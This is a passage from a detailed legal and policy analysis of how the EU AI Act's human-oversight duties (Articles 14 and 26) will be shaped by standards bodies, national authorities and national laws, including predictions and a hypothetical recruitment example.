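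Critics can reply that oversight depends more on how people behave than on how a system is built. According to a post on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025), the Act has providers manage risk within their own quality systems and accept some remaining risk, while supervisors check files and can trigger testing. Those files can prove that a system has an override button, but they are poor evidence that officials feel free to press it. *The Deployment of an AI System*, a course text on AI and data protection law, says that most organisational measures are left to data protection and sector-specific law, although Article 26 adds some duties. It stresses that data protection law gives people rights they can assert against specific uses of their data.

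Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the quality of human oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. The wording supports her argument, since neither law sets a minimum time for a review or requires any particular qualification. Article 14 of the AI Act covers more of the cases that matter than the GDPR does, but someone who has received a bad decision can do less with it. The benefits claimant needs both laws, and even together they do not clearly entitle her to a review by someone who has read her file.

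### Where national law enters

Member states do not transpose the Act, but it still gives them many responsibilities. Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, counted 88, of which 55 are categories of enforcement activity. Far fewer let a state change what human oversight means for the people involved.

| Article | What national law can decide |
|---|---|
| 2(11) | Whether workers get more favourable rules on their employer's use of AI, by law or collective agreement |
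| 5(5) | Whether police may use live biometric identification in public places, for which of the permitted purposes and under which detailed rules |
| 14(5) | Whether the two-person check is disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum |
| 26(3) | Which other duties deployers have |
| 26(10) | Whether to restrict biometric searches of recorded material further |
| 86(2) | Exceptions to the right to an explanation, if they comply with EU law |
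| 99(1) | Penalties and other enforcement measures, within the Act's limits |
| 99(8) | How far public authorities can face fines |

The exception in Article 14(5) could remove the Act's most precise oversight rule, the two-person check, and it has few conditions. Article 14(5) does not specify what makes the check disproportionate, so one country could waive it only for urgent searches and its neighbour for all police work. Nor does it require a state that drops the check to notify the Commission, whereas a state that authorises live biometric identification must notify the Commission of its rules within 30 days of adopting them. A lawyer might have to read both countries' police and immigration laws to learn how each uses the exception, much as with the right to human intervention under the LED.

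States' other choices on biometric identification can only make the rules stricter or keep them within the Act's limits. A state can refuse to allow live identification by police. If a state allows it, the police need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In urgent cases they may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

Article 2(11) allows laws such as the Czech draft on platform work, which may also protect employees outside the platform economy. A state could require a meeting with a manager before any dismissal that software recommends. Article 2(11) covers only workers, so it would not help people who claim benefits or borrow money.

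For claimants, Article 26(3) is probably the most important provision. It preserves deployers' other duties under national law, such as the Finnish duty to offer a non-automated review. A national parliament could probably also require a second caseworker to read the documents before a refusal, because that regulates how an office makes decisions. It would have a weaker legal case for requiring all benefits software sold in the country to disable the "confirm" button for two minutes, because that would be a national rule on product design, which the Act is supposed to harmonise.

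Penalties could differ most for public bodies. A provider that breaches Article 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). But each state decides how far it can fine its own authorities, so it could set a very low limit for the benefits office or perhaps rule out fines. The Act also sets no specific maximum fine for failing to carry out a fundamental rights assessment or refusing an explanation under Article 86, so the penalty for ignoring the claimant's request will depend on national law.

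## Who decides what AI Act oversight means in practice: standards bodies, national authorities and national laws

A year before the duties for high-risk systems start, a benefits office cannot yet look up what "effectively overseen" requires of its software or its staff. Experts at two private standards organisations are drafting technical rules for the software. National authorities will check both the software and the office, though most states were late in appointing them. A few national parliaments have also passed AI laws, and Italy's law reserves some decisions for people.

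### How a private standard gets legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set only essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission described how this works for the AI Act in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, to write a standard. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the text, and anyone with an interest can comment during a public enquiry. The Commission assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means an authority must accept that its system meets the requirements the standard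 covers unless the authority can show otherwise.

The standard is voluntary, so providers may prove in some other way that their design complies with Article 14. Few are likely to try, because following the standard is safer and probably cheaper. The standard could therefore become the working definition of human oversight for most of the software on the market.

The standard would define only the provider's part. The Commission's request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, so it includes Article 14 but not Article 26. A benefits office therefore cannot rely on the standard for a presumption that its officials have enough training, authority or support.

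Under the checklist that the Commission will use to assess the standards, requirements should likewise concern a product's design and properties, not an operator's competence or resources. Tests should be reproducible, and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Drafters should also avoid interpreting legal requirements, which is difficult here because making "effectively overseen" testable involves interpreting it.

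### The draft standard on human oversight

JTC 21 first put human oversight into a draft that also covered logging and transparency, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, which adopts European standards. The institute's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a separate Part 3, registered on 11 March 2026. DIN, Germany's national standards body, published the draft of that part, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to its own *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

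The draft is meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It applies to every sector, so the same clauses would cover benefits software and a surgical robot. Copies cost at least €105.20, but DIN publishes the table of contents for free. The headings match many of the gaps in Article 14. The last column below gives questions that such clauses could answer for the benefits office or the police.

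| Left open by the Act | Topics in the draft | What they could settle |
|---|---|---|
| When a person must act | Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention, continuous monitoring; reaction timeframe | Whether an official must look at a case before the refusal goes out |
| How to deal with automation bias | Awareness of the bias; testing for it | Whether the provider must find out how often officials follow a wrong score |
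| What an override involves | Separate functions to disregard, override and reverse an output | Whether an official can undo a refusal that has already taken effect |
| How much one person can oversee | Overload and conflict; review of oversight assignments | Whether the provider must plan for an official with 60 files an hour |
| What providers may leave to deployers | Conditions for such measures; limits on the remaining risk | Whether an instruction can replace a better screen |
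| What "separately verified" means | Mechanisms to keep reviewers independent | Whether the second officer may see the first officer's answer |

The choice among the three kinds of measure in the first row matters most to the benefits claimant. If a provider could choose retrospective review for benefit refusals, the software could refuse her claim today and a person might check it weeks later, perhaps as part of a sample. Article 14 would allow this only if it was commensurate with the risk, so whether a provider could do it depends on how strictly the standard ties each kind of measure to the harm an error would cause.

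Testing for automation bias would go further than the awareness that the Act requires. A provider could give trained officials 100 files, 20 of them with deliberately wrong scores, and count how many of the errors they caught. But the draft's clauses on automation bias take up less than a page, which is very little space for a test protocol. Remote biometric identification, where the Act is more exact, gets more than two pages. If the draft required testing without setting a method or a threshold, some providers could run this experiment while others just handed out a questionnaire.

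The biometric part also has a clause on the competence of the people who check matches. This seems to conflict with the Commission's checklist, under which standards should not regulate an operator's competence. The drafters may have avoided this conflict by requiring the provider to describe the necessary skills in its instructions, which the police would have to follow under Article 26.

### Whether the standard will be ready

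The first request, from May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025. In 2025, the European Commission replaced it with a new request that set a deadline of August 2026. The draft on human oversight went out for comments that same month.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could, exceptionally, skip the formal vote that normally follows a successful enquiry. JTC 21 would then deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If CEN and CENELEC use this route for human oversight, a trade union that objected to retrospective review in September 2026 could see the standard published unchanged.

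The quality management standard, EN 18286, gives some idea of how long the oversight standard might take. In late October 2025, CEN-CENELEC expected to open the enquiry on EN 18286 within weeks. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference. If the oversight standard also took about eleven months from enquiry to citation, the Commission would cite it around July 2027, leaving providers little time to redesign anything before the duties start five months later.

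The Commission can also reject standards. It refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, partly because the standard's concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's. When Commission staff reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, they found several problems, including with the level of detail.

If the standards fail or come too late, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that it writes itself and that also give a presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any but would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance. Guidelines on the high-risk requirements could cover questions the standard cannot, such as how much time Article 26 requires an office to give its officials,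 but a provider that followed them would get no presumption of conformity.

### Private drafters and public rights

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how these standards are made. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot find out who the experts work for. It said the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients, because the standards have legal effect and concern fundamental rights.

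The Court of Justice has given this argument some support. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) it treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The Commission accepts both rulings but applies them only to standards it has cited in the Official Journal. Drafts and minutes stay confidential before citation, when access would be most useful to anyone hoping to change the text.

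The Commission replied that it monitors the drafting closely, with seven officials registered as observers, and that it checks the result. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard. Consumer groups and trade unions take part with EU funding, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness. The Commission also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

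That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The Commission has no official statistics on whom the experts represent, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each of them. A consultant with corporate clients might well have answered "independent". A headcount also doesn't show who wrote the clauses, and a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years much more easily than a disability group can.

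The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). This clears the Commission's conduct but does not settle whether a technical committee should be making these choices. Engineers can measure how quickly a person notices an alert, but they have no special expertise in how long a claimant should go without rent money before a retrospective review catches an error. Parliament and the Council could have answered such questions in Article 14, but they chose the wording "as appropriate and proportionate" instead.

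### Which states have appointed authorities

Every member state had to designate at least one market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test certain systems before sale, by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that some states had not made formal designations a week before the deadline.

Progress since then has been slow. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list included a single point of contact, the authority that speaks for a country, for eight of the 27 member states. The list still had eight in April, and the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of those, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting final adoption.

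The official list lags behind national law. For example, it had no entry for Finland, whose law had been in force since January. A tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, is more complete. On 17 June 2026 it listed nine states that had designated both kinds of authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had appointed one authority, had made an announcement or had a bill pending. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed none.

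Germany has since left the middle group. Its implementing law took effect on 29 July and put the Federal Network Agency in charge of supervision and complaints, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Denmark may belong in a lower group. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor, although the tracker lists a Danish law that appointed three authorities a year earlier. One possible explanation is that this law does not cover the transparency rules that had just started to apply.

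The Commission can open infringement procedures against states that are late, but its timing is hard to predict. It sent letters to 18 states over the Data Governance Act, as Agence Europe reported, and then issued ten reasoned opinions fifteen months after that law began to apply. The EU's deforestation regulation required states to name authorities by 30 December 2023, but Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland got their first letters almost three years later, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026).

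### How a regulator's background could matter

The Act lets states choose which kind of body supervises AI, and their choices vary widely. The table shows the main or coordinating authority in fifteen states, based mostly on the Future of Life Institute's tracker as of June 2026.

| Field of the main authority | Appointed | Proposed or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms and communications | Cyprus, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Slovenia | Czech Republic, Romania, Sweden |
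| Cybersecurity | Italy | |
| Digital government or digital innovation | Denmark, Malta | |
| Government minister | Hungary | |
| Data protection | | Luxembourg |
| Consumer protection | | France |
| New body for AI | | Poland |

Spain set up a specialised AI agency in 2023, and the Netherlands plans to have its data protection authority and its digital infrastructure inspectorate coordinate together. Telecoms regulators are the most common choice. Cullen International (2026) found that nine of the 19 countries it compared had given them enforcement powers.

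The coordinating authority often does only part of the work. Ireland, for example, spread supervision over 15 existing bodies (Euronews, 2025). *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a September 2026 survey of the EU and three neighbouring countries, classed 67% of countries as federated, with powers spread over several sectoral authorities, and 27% as centralised. These shares are approximate because the categories are hard to apply. The survey classes the Netherlands as centralised, although the Dutch draft law would use ten authorities.

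No authority has applied Article 14 to a high-risk system yet, so any account of how a regulator's background affects its findings is informed guesswork. Suppose inspectors in three countries examine the same benefits software, used in offices with a target of 60 files an hour. A product safety inspector would probably start with the technical documentation, test the override function and ask whether the provider followed the standard. A data protection inspector, used to asking whether a decision was "solely" automated, might ask how often officials depart from the score. A labour inspector would be quicker to notice the hourly target. All three could reasonably claim to be checking human oversight, but the product safety inspector might be the only one to find no problems.

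The Act steers the supervision of police, border and court systems towards a data protection approach. States must appoint their data protection authority to supervise these systems, or a body that meets the same conditions under the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), according to the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Member States responsibilities infographic* (2024). Financial supervisors generally oversee banks' systems. Neither rule covers benefits software, so its supervisor may be a telecoms regulator with less experience of fundamental rights than the body that supervises police systems.

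When an authority inspects a state body, its independence could matter as much as its expertise. Hungary's market surveillance authority is its Minister for Enterprise Development, who would have to supervise software used by other parts of the same government. The Act requires authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but it does not require the "complete independence" that the Court relied on when it ruled against Germany over its data protection supervisors in 2010. It is therefore uncertain whether the Court would object to Hungary's arrangement.

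States must also name authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen, and all 27 have done so. Hungary and Latvia each have one on the Commission's list, and Belgium, Germany and Spain have 20. These authorities can demand documents that providers and deployers keep under the Act and, if those are not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system, but they cannot impose the Act's fines. An equality body could therefore obtain evidence that human review at the benefits office is nominal, but it would need another authority to act on that evidence.

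### What national AI laws add

Italy was the first member state to have a national law implementing the Act. Law 132/2025 has been in force since 10 October 2025. It appoints authorities, and several of its clauses also specify which decisions must be made by people.

| Area | What the Italian law provides | Compared with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (Article 7) | AI supports prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and the decision always rests with the medical professional; patients have a right to know that AI is in use | Adds: the Act does not reserve medical decisions for doctors |
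| Public administration (Article 14) | AI may only support official decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for them | Adds: the Act lets an authority automate decisions if someone oversees the system |
| Courts (Article 15) | Judges alone decide on the interpretation of the law, the facts, the evidence and the ruling | Makes binding what the Act has only in a recital |
| Professions such as law (Article 13) | AI may do only instrumental and supporting tasks, and the professional must tell the client about it | Adds: most of these uses are not high-risk |

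For the benefits claimant, the clause on public administration seems an improvement, because an Italian authority could not let an AI system refuse her by itself. But the clause doesn't specify how an official must reach the decision. An official who confirms a refusal after eight seconds is still responsible for it, and the law sets no minimum for what the official must read. The clause may even make nominal review more attractive, since an office that wants the speed of automation now needs a human name on every decision.

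In 2019 Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted algorithmic decisions by public bodies on condition that a human could check, confirm or reject the result and that people could understand how the algorithm worked. That case law also covers simple rule-based programs, so in this respect it goes further than the 2025 law, which deals only with AI.

Article 3 of the Italian law also provides that the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU Act. This protects the law from the charge of adding rules to a harmonised market, but it makes the clauses on doctors and officials harder to interpret. They are probably best read as regulating how a hospital or ministry takes decisions, rather than the product itself, which Article 26(3) of the Act allows. But if a manufacturer sold a diagnostic system that EU law approved for use without a doctor, an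 Italian hospital could buy it but apparently could not use it as its maker intended.

Spain's draft law repeats the EU oversight duty and makes it more exact by setting penalties for breaching it. When the government presented the draft in March 2025, its example of a serious infringement was using a biometric system to monitor employees' attendance without human oversight. The fines would range from €500,000 to €7.5 million, or from 1% to 2% of worldwide turnover, well below the Act's maximum. The example may not quite fit the Act, because a system that only checks whether employees are who they claim to be does not count as high-risk biometrics. The law was still a draft in June 2026.

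Most other national AI laws deal with institutions. In April 2026, Cullen International found that only Denmark, Finland and Italy, of the 19 countries it covered, had AI laws in place, while another nine had bills. The Danish and Finnish laws are mainly about authorities, procedures and penalties, and offer officials little guidance on how to review a file. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. He concludes that enforcement is now a greater test of the single market than national rules are.

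That seems right for laws with AI in their title, but a map of them would omit general statutes such as Finland's administrative procedure act.

### What happens when authorities disagree

Suppose an Irish authority finds that officials need a supervisor's password to depart from the benefits software's recommendation, and concludes that they cannot oversee the software effectively. Under Article 79 of the Act, it can order the provider to fix the problem within at most 15 working days. If the provider refuses, the authority can restrict or ban the software in Ireland, and must notify the Commission and the other member states.

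The other authorities then have three months to object. If neither they nor the Commission objects, the Irish measure counts as justified, and every other state must take appropriate action against the software. If Lithuania's authority objects because it considers the password a sensible safeguard, the case goes to the Commission under the safeguard procedure in Article 81. The Commission consults the Irish authority and the provider, then decides within six months of the original notification whether Ireland must lift the ban or the other states must follow it.

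This is a stronger tool than anything in the 1995 Directive, because one authority's reading of Article 14 can take effect across the EU within months. If the defect came from the harmonised standard, the Commission must also start the procedure for reviewing that standard.

But the procedure starts only when an authority acts. If Lithuania examines the same software and finds nothing wrong, Ireland has no measure to object to. The procedure also suits product defects better than failings at the office using the product, because an authority has to notify the others only if it considers that the problem extends beyond its own country. A problem such as one office's target of 60 files an hour is usually confined to one country.

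The European AI Board, which has one representative per member state, could discuss such differences. Marcelin notes that the Board's role is limited to advice and coordination. It can recommend a common reading of "necessary support", but national authorities don't have to adopt it. Under the GDPR, by contrast, data protection authorities must cooperate on cross-border cases, and the EDPB can settle some of their disputes with a binding decision.

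Late appointments have also weakened the Board's work. In July 2025, the AI Office, the Commission department responsible for the Act, asked states to nominate people for the Board's subgroups. It advised states without authorities to send someone from the body they expected to appoint (Gross, 2025, *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*). Some of the people discussing enforcement therefore came from bodies that could not yet enforce the Act.

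The AI Office can impose a single reading only where it is the supervisor. It already has sole charge of general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that it also supervise AI systems built on such a model by the model's own developer, and those integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on a later draft regulation on how the Office would conduct proceedings about AI systems. Under the Commission's proposal, a company that sold a benefits tool based on its own language model might answer to the Office for the tool's design, while a small firm that built the same tool on another company's model would answer to a national authority, which might read Article 14 differently.

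## What the data protection record predicts for the AI Act

National authorities could read Article 14 of the AI Act differently, but they may not. Political scientists have studied for more than twenty years why member states implement the same EU law differently. Their findings help separate the problems likely to recur under the AI Act from those that depended on transposition.

### Why states implement the same rule differently

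One explanation is that countries differ in how seriously they take the duty to comply. *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (Falkner and Treib, 2007) summarises a study of six labour law directives in the fifteen states that were in the EU before 2004. The team interviewed more than 180 experts and compared 90 cases, but found no single factor that predicted compliance. Two popular theories explained the results poorly. One holds that states resist EU rules that clash with their existing policies, and the other that states struggle to comply when many actors can block a bill. In *Worlds of compliance*, Falkner, Hartlapp and Treib call such explanations "sometimes-true theories".

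The team instead grouped most of the countries by their usual behaviour. In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, the wish to comply normally outweighed domestic objections. Austria, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK usually complied unless doing so conflicted with an important domestic interest. France, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal often did nothing until the Commission intervened, and many of the laws they then passed were correct only on the surface.

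The Greek police data law, which parliament passed only after the Commission decided to go to court, fits this description well. The Commission's letters to Finland and Sweden about their police data laws fit it less well.

Falkner and Treib's follow-up study is more useful for the AI Act. It examined three directives on working time and equal treatment in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. These countries mostly transposed the rules correctly and on time, but many of the rules remained "dead letters" in practice. Falkner and Treib put Ireland and Italy in the same group. In the four countries studied, employees rarely sued, unions were weak and equality bodies lacked resources. Labour inspectors often had a technical background and knew little about working time or discrimination. A telecoms regulator inspecting benefits software might have the same problem.

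These country labels need some caution, because the "dead letters" may have as much to do with the policy field as with the countries. Falkner and Treib's directives all came from social policy. Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama (2016), in *Notified and Substantive Compliance with the EU Law in an Enlarged Europe*, found that central and eastern European members did not lag behind western ones in practice, except in social policy, so both findings can be right.

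States can also comply with a directive and still have different rules, which Thomann calls customisation in *Customizing Europe*. She compared the veterinary drug rules of four member states and concluded that theories of compliance could not fully explain the differences.

*Moving beyond (non-)compliance* (Thomann and Zhelyazkova, 2017) describes a simpler example, car inspections. An EU directive required a roadworthiness test every other year from a car's fourth year, but let states require earlier or more frequent tests. In 2006, only 9 of 25 countries had transposed the rule literally. Fourteen required an earlier first test, and ten required annual tests after the first one.

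Thomann and Zhelyazkova used expert reports for the Commission to code how 27 states had adapted 31 directives. In justice and home affairs, where most of the rules concerned refugees and migrants, national law was less restrictive than the directive in 74% of observations. In environmental policy, it was more restrictive in 63%. The policy field and the kind of flexibility in the EU text seemed to matter more than any national style. They could code only the provisions whose adaptation the experts had commented on, so the percentages do not show how often states adapt EU law overall.

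When countries adapt an EU rule, they can improve or worsen how it works in practice. *'I did it my way'* (Zhelyazkova and Thomann, 2021) compared national laws with practice in 277 country-directive pairs. The estimated chance of several major practical problems was 7% where national law was stricter or more concrete than the directive, and 53% where it was laxer. Adding rules was associated with worse results, with an estimated chance of 49% where states had added two rules on average and 6% where they had left out two.

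For example, a French law on equal pay specified what employers and employees had to negotiate about. Poland and Spain introduced three kinds of fines for airlines and other carriers that brought in irregular migrants, but did not specify when each applied. The findings are correlations across only 17 directives, but they suggest that elaboration helps when it specifies what officials must do and can do harm when it only adds categories, as in the Dutch police data law.

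The evidence on discretion is weaker. Zhelyazkova and Thomann write that directives with more optional clauses were more likely to have one major problem in practice, but their table shows the opposite.

The evidence that administrative capacity matters is clearer. *Policy complexity and implementation performance in the European Union* (Haag, Hurka and Kaplaner, 2024) analysed 998 directives from 1994 to 2022. States transposed complex directives later and faced more infringement procedures over them, but these problems were somewhat smaller in states with more capable administrations. Fifteen earlier studies had disagreed about the effects of complexity, perhaps because most of them measured it by counting recitals.

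*When Practice Goes beyond Legislators' Expectations* (Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama, 2018) found that officials who apply EU rules often do more than national law requires, especially where society supports the policy. So a benefits office working under a vague statute may still review its files carefully.

Almost all of this research is about directives, so the findings on how parliaments adapt EU texts are of limited use for Article 14 of the AI Act. Those on inspectors, lawsuits and administrative capacity are more relevant, because a regulation like the Act depends on them too. Angelova, Dannwolf and Koenig (2012) also warn that reviews of compliance research give a mixed picture, so these results don't justify great confidence in predictions about any particular country.

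### Testing the analogy

The argument that the AI Act will repeat the data protection record has three premises and a conclusion:

1. EU law states the duty of human oversight in abstract words.
2. National bodies decide what the words require.
3. EU institutions rarely correct them.
4. Therefore, the duty will come to mean different things in different countries.

The AI Act is abstract, and its phrase "effectively overseen" is little more specific for a provider than "human intervention" was for the police. A common standard should make the provider's duty more exact if it arrives in time, but no such standard will cover the deployer's duty to assign suitable people. The first premise therefore holds better for a deployer, such as a benefits office, than for the provider that sells it software.

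National bodies have less say over the AI Act than over a directive, because Article 14 applies even if a parliament overlooks it.

But direct application does not guarantee that courts will interpret a rule the same way. The two Amsterdam rulings on Uber conflicted even though Article 22 of the GDPR applies directly.

Selling the same product across the EU should have a stronger unifying effect. A company that sells recruitment software in 27 countries has good reason to build one interface, because every national version would need its own design, testing and documentation. This argument is weaker for benefits software, which must follow one country's benefits law and may be an authority's own work.

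EU institutions can also correct product defects more easily than they could correct national data protection laws. Under the safeguard procedure, one member state's objection to an AI system can lead to action in every member state.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also gave the AI Office a larger role. With some exceptions, the Office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the provider's corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises deployers in that group, but national authorities still supervise all other deployers. If a benefits office buys such a system, the AI Office can examine its design, but only a national authority can examine how officials use it.

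The AI Office may have little capacity to spare. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The European AI Board discussed enforcement priorities and cooperation between national authorities at its September meeting (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*), but it cannot impose a common interpretation.

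The Court of Justice can impose a common interpretation, but slowly. It ruled on SCHUFA's credit scores more than five years after the original complaint. If the first dispute about oversight under the AI Act began in December 2027 and took as long, the Court would rule in early 2033.

The analogy is therefore weak for product design, fairly strong for staffing, and strongest for the police exceptions and enforcement.

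### Four predictions

The predictions below run to the end of 2031, four years after the duties start for most high-risk uses. The percentages are rough judgements.

| Area | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider design | Systems sold in several member states will have the same oversight functions and instructions in each, apart from the language | 85% | Several large providers sell versions with different override or stop functions because national authorities required them |
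| Deployer staffing | Reviewers' time and training will vary widely among users of the same system | 90% | A survey in at least five countries finds similar times and training among these users |
| Law enforcement exceptions | Some states will waive the two-person check on biometric matches for some police or border uses, while others will keep it for all | 75% | Every state keeps the check, or all adopt nearly the same exception |
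| Enforcement intensity | The most active authorities will inspect deployers at least five times as often as the least active, relative to the number of deployers | 90% | Inspection rates are closer than that, or no authority inspects any deployers |

The main risk to the prediction about design is that the standard arrives late, leaving providers to work out for themselves what Article 14 requires. Two recruitment systems might then differ a great deal, but each would probably still be the same in Lisbon as in Riga, so the differences would be between companies rather than countries. The prediction does not cover software made for one country's authorities.

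Staffing is harder to standardise because the deployer decides how to organise it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies asked about human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether that person has time to read a file.

There is perhaps a 65% chance that employers and sectors will explain more of the variation in staffing than countries do. Zhelyazkova and Thomann found that the ways states customised EU rules varied more within countries than between them. A bank and a hospital in the same city may well differ more in how they train their reviewers than two banks in neighbouring countries do.

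Police exceptions may differ between states because Article 14(5) gives national legislators discretion. Thomann and Zhelyazkova found that states tended to adapt EU rules in the direction the text allowed, and this exception only allows them to weaken the check. National ministries may also weigh the risks differently. *Bureaucratic politics in customized implementation of the EU Single Use Plastics Directive* identifies blame avoidance and reputation seeking as reasons for differences between France and Germany. An interior ministry that fears blame for a wrongful arrest might keep the second reviewer, while one that wants a reputation for speed might drop it.

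This prediction is less certain because the check applies by default, so all 27 countries could keep it without taking any decision if their parliaments are busy or uninterested. Testing the prediction may also take work. The Act requires police to report each year on their biometric searches of recorded material, but the reports go to national authorities and can combine several deployments.

The data protection record best supports the prediction about enforcement, because maximum fines differed enormously between member states and many authorities lacked staff. Appointing an AI authority early is not good evidence that a state will enforce the Act well, since the four central European countries in Falkner and Treib's study mostly transposed directives on time but still enforced them weakly.

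### One recruitment system in three countries

A hypothetical logistics company uses the same AI system to hire warehouse workers in three member states. The system scores every applicant from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting those below 40. A recruiter must confirm each rejection.

The interface and instructions are the same in every country. The interface shows the application next to the score, lets the recruiter override the recommendation and has a button that stops the whole batch. The instructions require the recruiter to read the application before confirming. In each country, the software recommends rejecting 1,500 applicants, of whom 100 are qualified. All the details in the table are invented.

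| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time per rejection | 5 minutes | 90 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Training | Two days, with practice on wrong scores | Half a day on the software | A 20-minute video |
| Worker consultation | The works council negotiates a daily limit on files | The union comments on the plan | None; the company only informs staff |
| Inspection | Labour inspectors check the logs every year | A telecoms regulator requests documents after a complaint | None in the first four years |
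| Usual penalty for inadequate review | A fine | An order to retrain reviewers | A warning |
| Qualified applicants whom reviewers rescue | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The reviews take 125 hours in Country A and just over six in Country C, so the company saves almost 119 hours by reviewing less carefully in Country C. Country C carries out no inspections and at worst issues a warning, so the company has little legal reason to take more time.

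Some of these differences are lawful. The Act doesn't set a number of minutes or training days, so the company could argue that it complies in both A and B. Its practice in C would be much harder to defend, because 15 seconds is hardly enough to read an application, and deployers must follow the provider's instructions. Rejected applicants in C could also argue that the decisions counted as solely automated under the GDPR. The Act requires the same minimum in C as elsewhere, but nobody has checked whether the company meets it.

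Worker consultation depends mostly on national labour law. Article 26(7) of the Act requires employers only to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, following national procedures where these exist. It is unclear whether outside job applicants count as affected workers, although another paragraph gives them a right to know about the system.

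The company could remove some of the differences itself by adopting Country A's training and review times everywhere. A large employer might do this to simplify management or avoid a scandal. It could equally adopt Country C's practice wherever inspectors are unlikely to visit.

An equality body in Country C could still investigate. Since the July amendment, it must ask the market surveillance authority rather than the company for documents kept under the Act, unless other law lets it ask the company directly. The authority must answer without undue delay, even if it has never inspected a recruiter.

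### Could oversight be uniform but weak?

Some of the same facts support a more pessimistic view, that the main risk is oversight becoming equally weak everywhere. Providers in every country want to keep costs down, and so do most deployers, whereas the argument that abstract words produce divergence depends on the people interpreting them wanting different things. If an override button and a warning about automation bias are enough to meet the standard, most providers may supply only those, and most deployers may add a short training video. Country C's practice would then become normal in A and B too.

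The data protection record supports this view more than a focus on national differences would suggest. Every member state had a version of the 1995 rule on automated decisions, but they barely enforced it. EDRi's researchers found that safeguards generally fell short even in countries that had copied the strict test for sensitive police data.

A common standard could still help considerably. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that standards should make it easier to turn legal requirements into concrete processes. If the oversight standard required providers to test whether reviewers notice wrong scores, a recruiter in Country C would at least get software that had passed that test. The standard would not give the recruiter more than 15 seconds per application, because it does not cover staffing.

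For product design, shared weakness is probably a greater risk than divergence, because the forces that make products uniform would also spread a poor design across the EU. For staffing and enforcement, the most likely result is a low average with a few countries or sectors well above it. Those differences would count as divergence, but making everyone match the average would leave applicants in Country A worse off.

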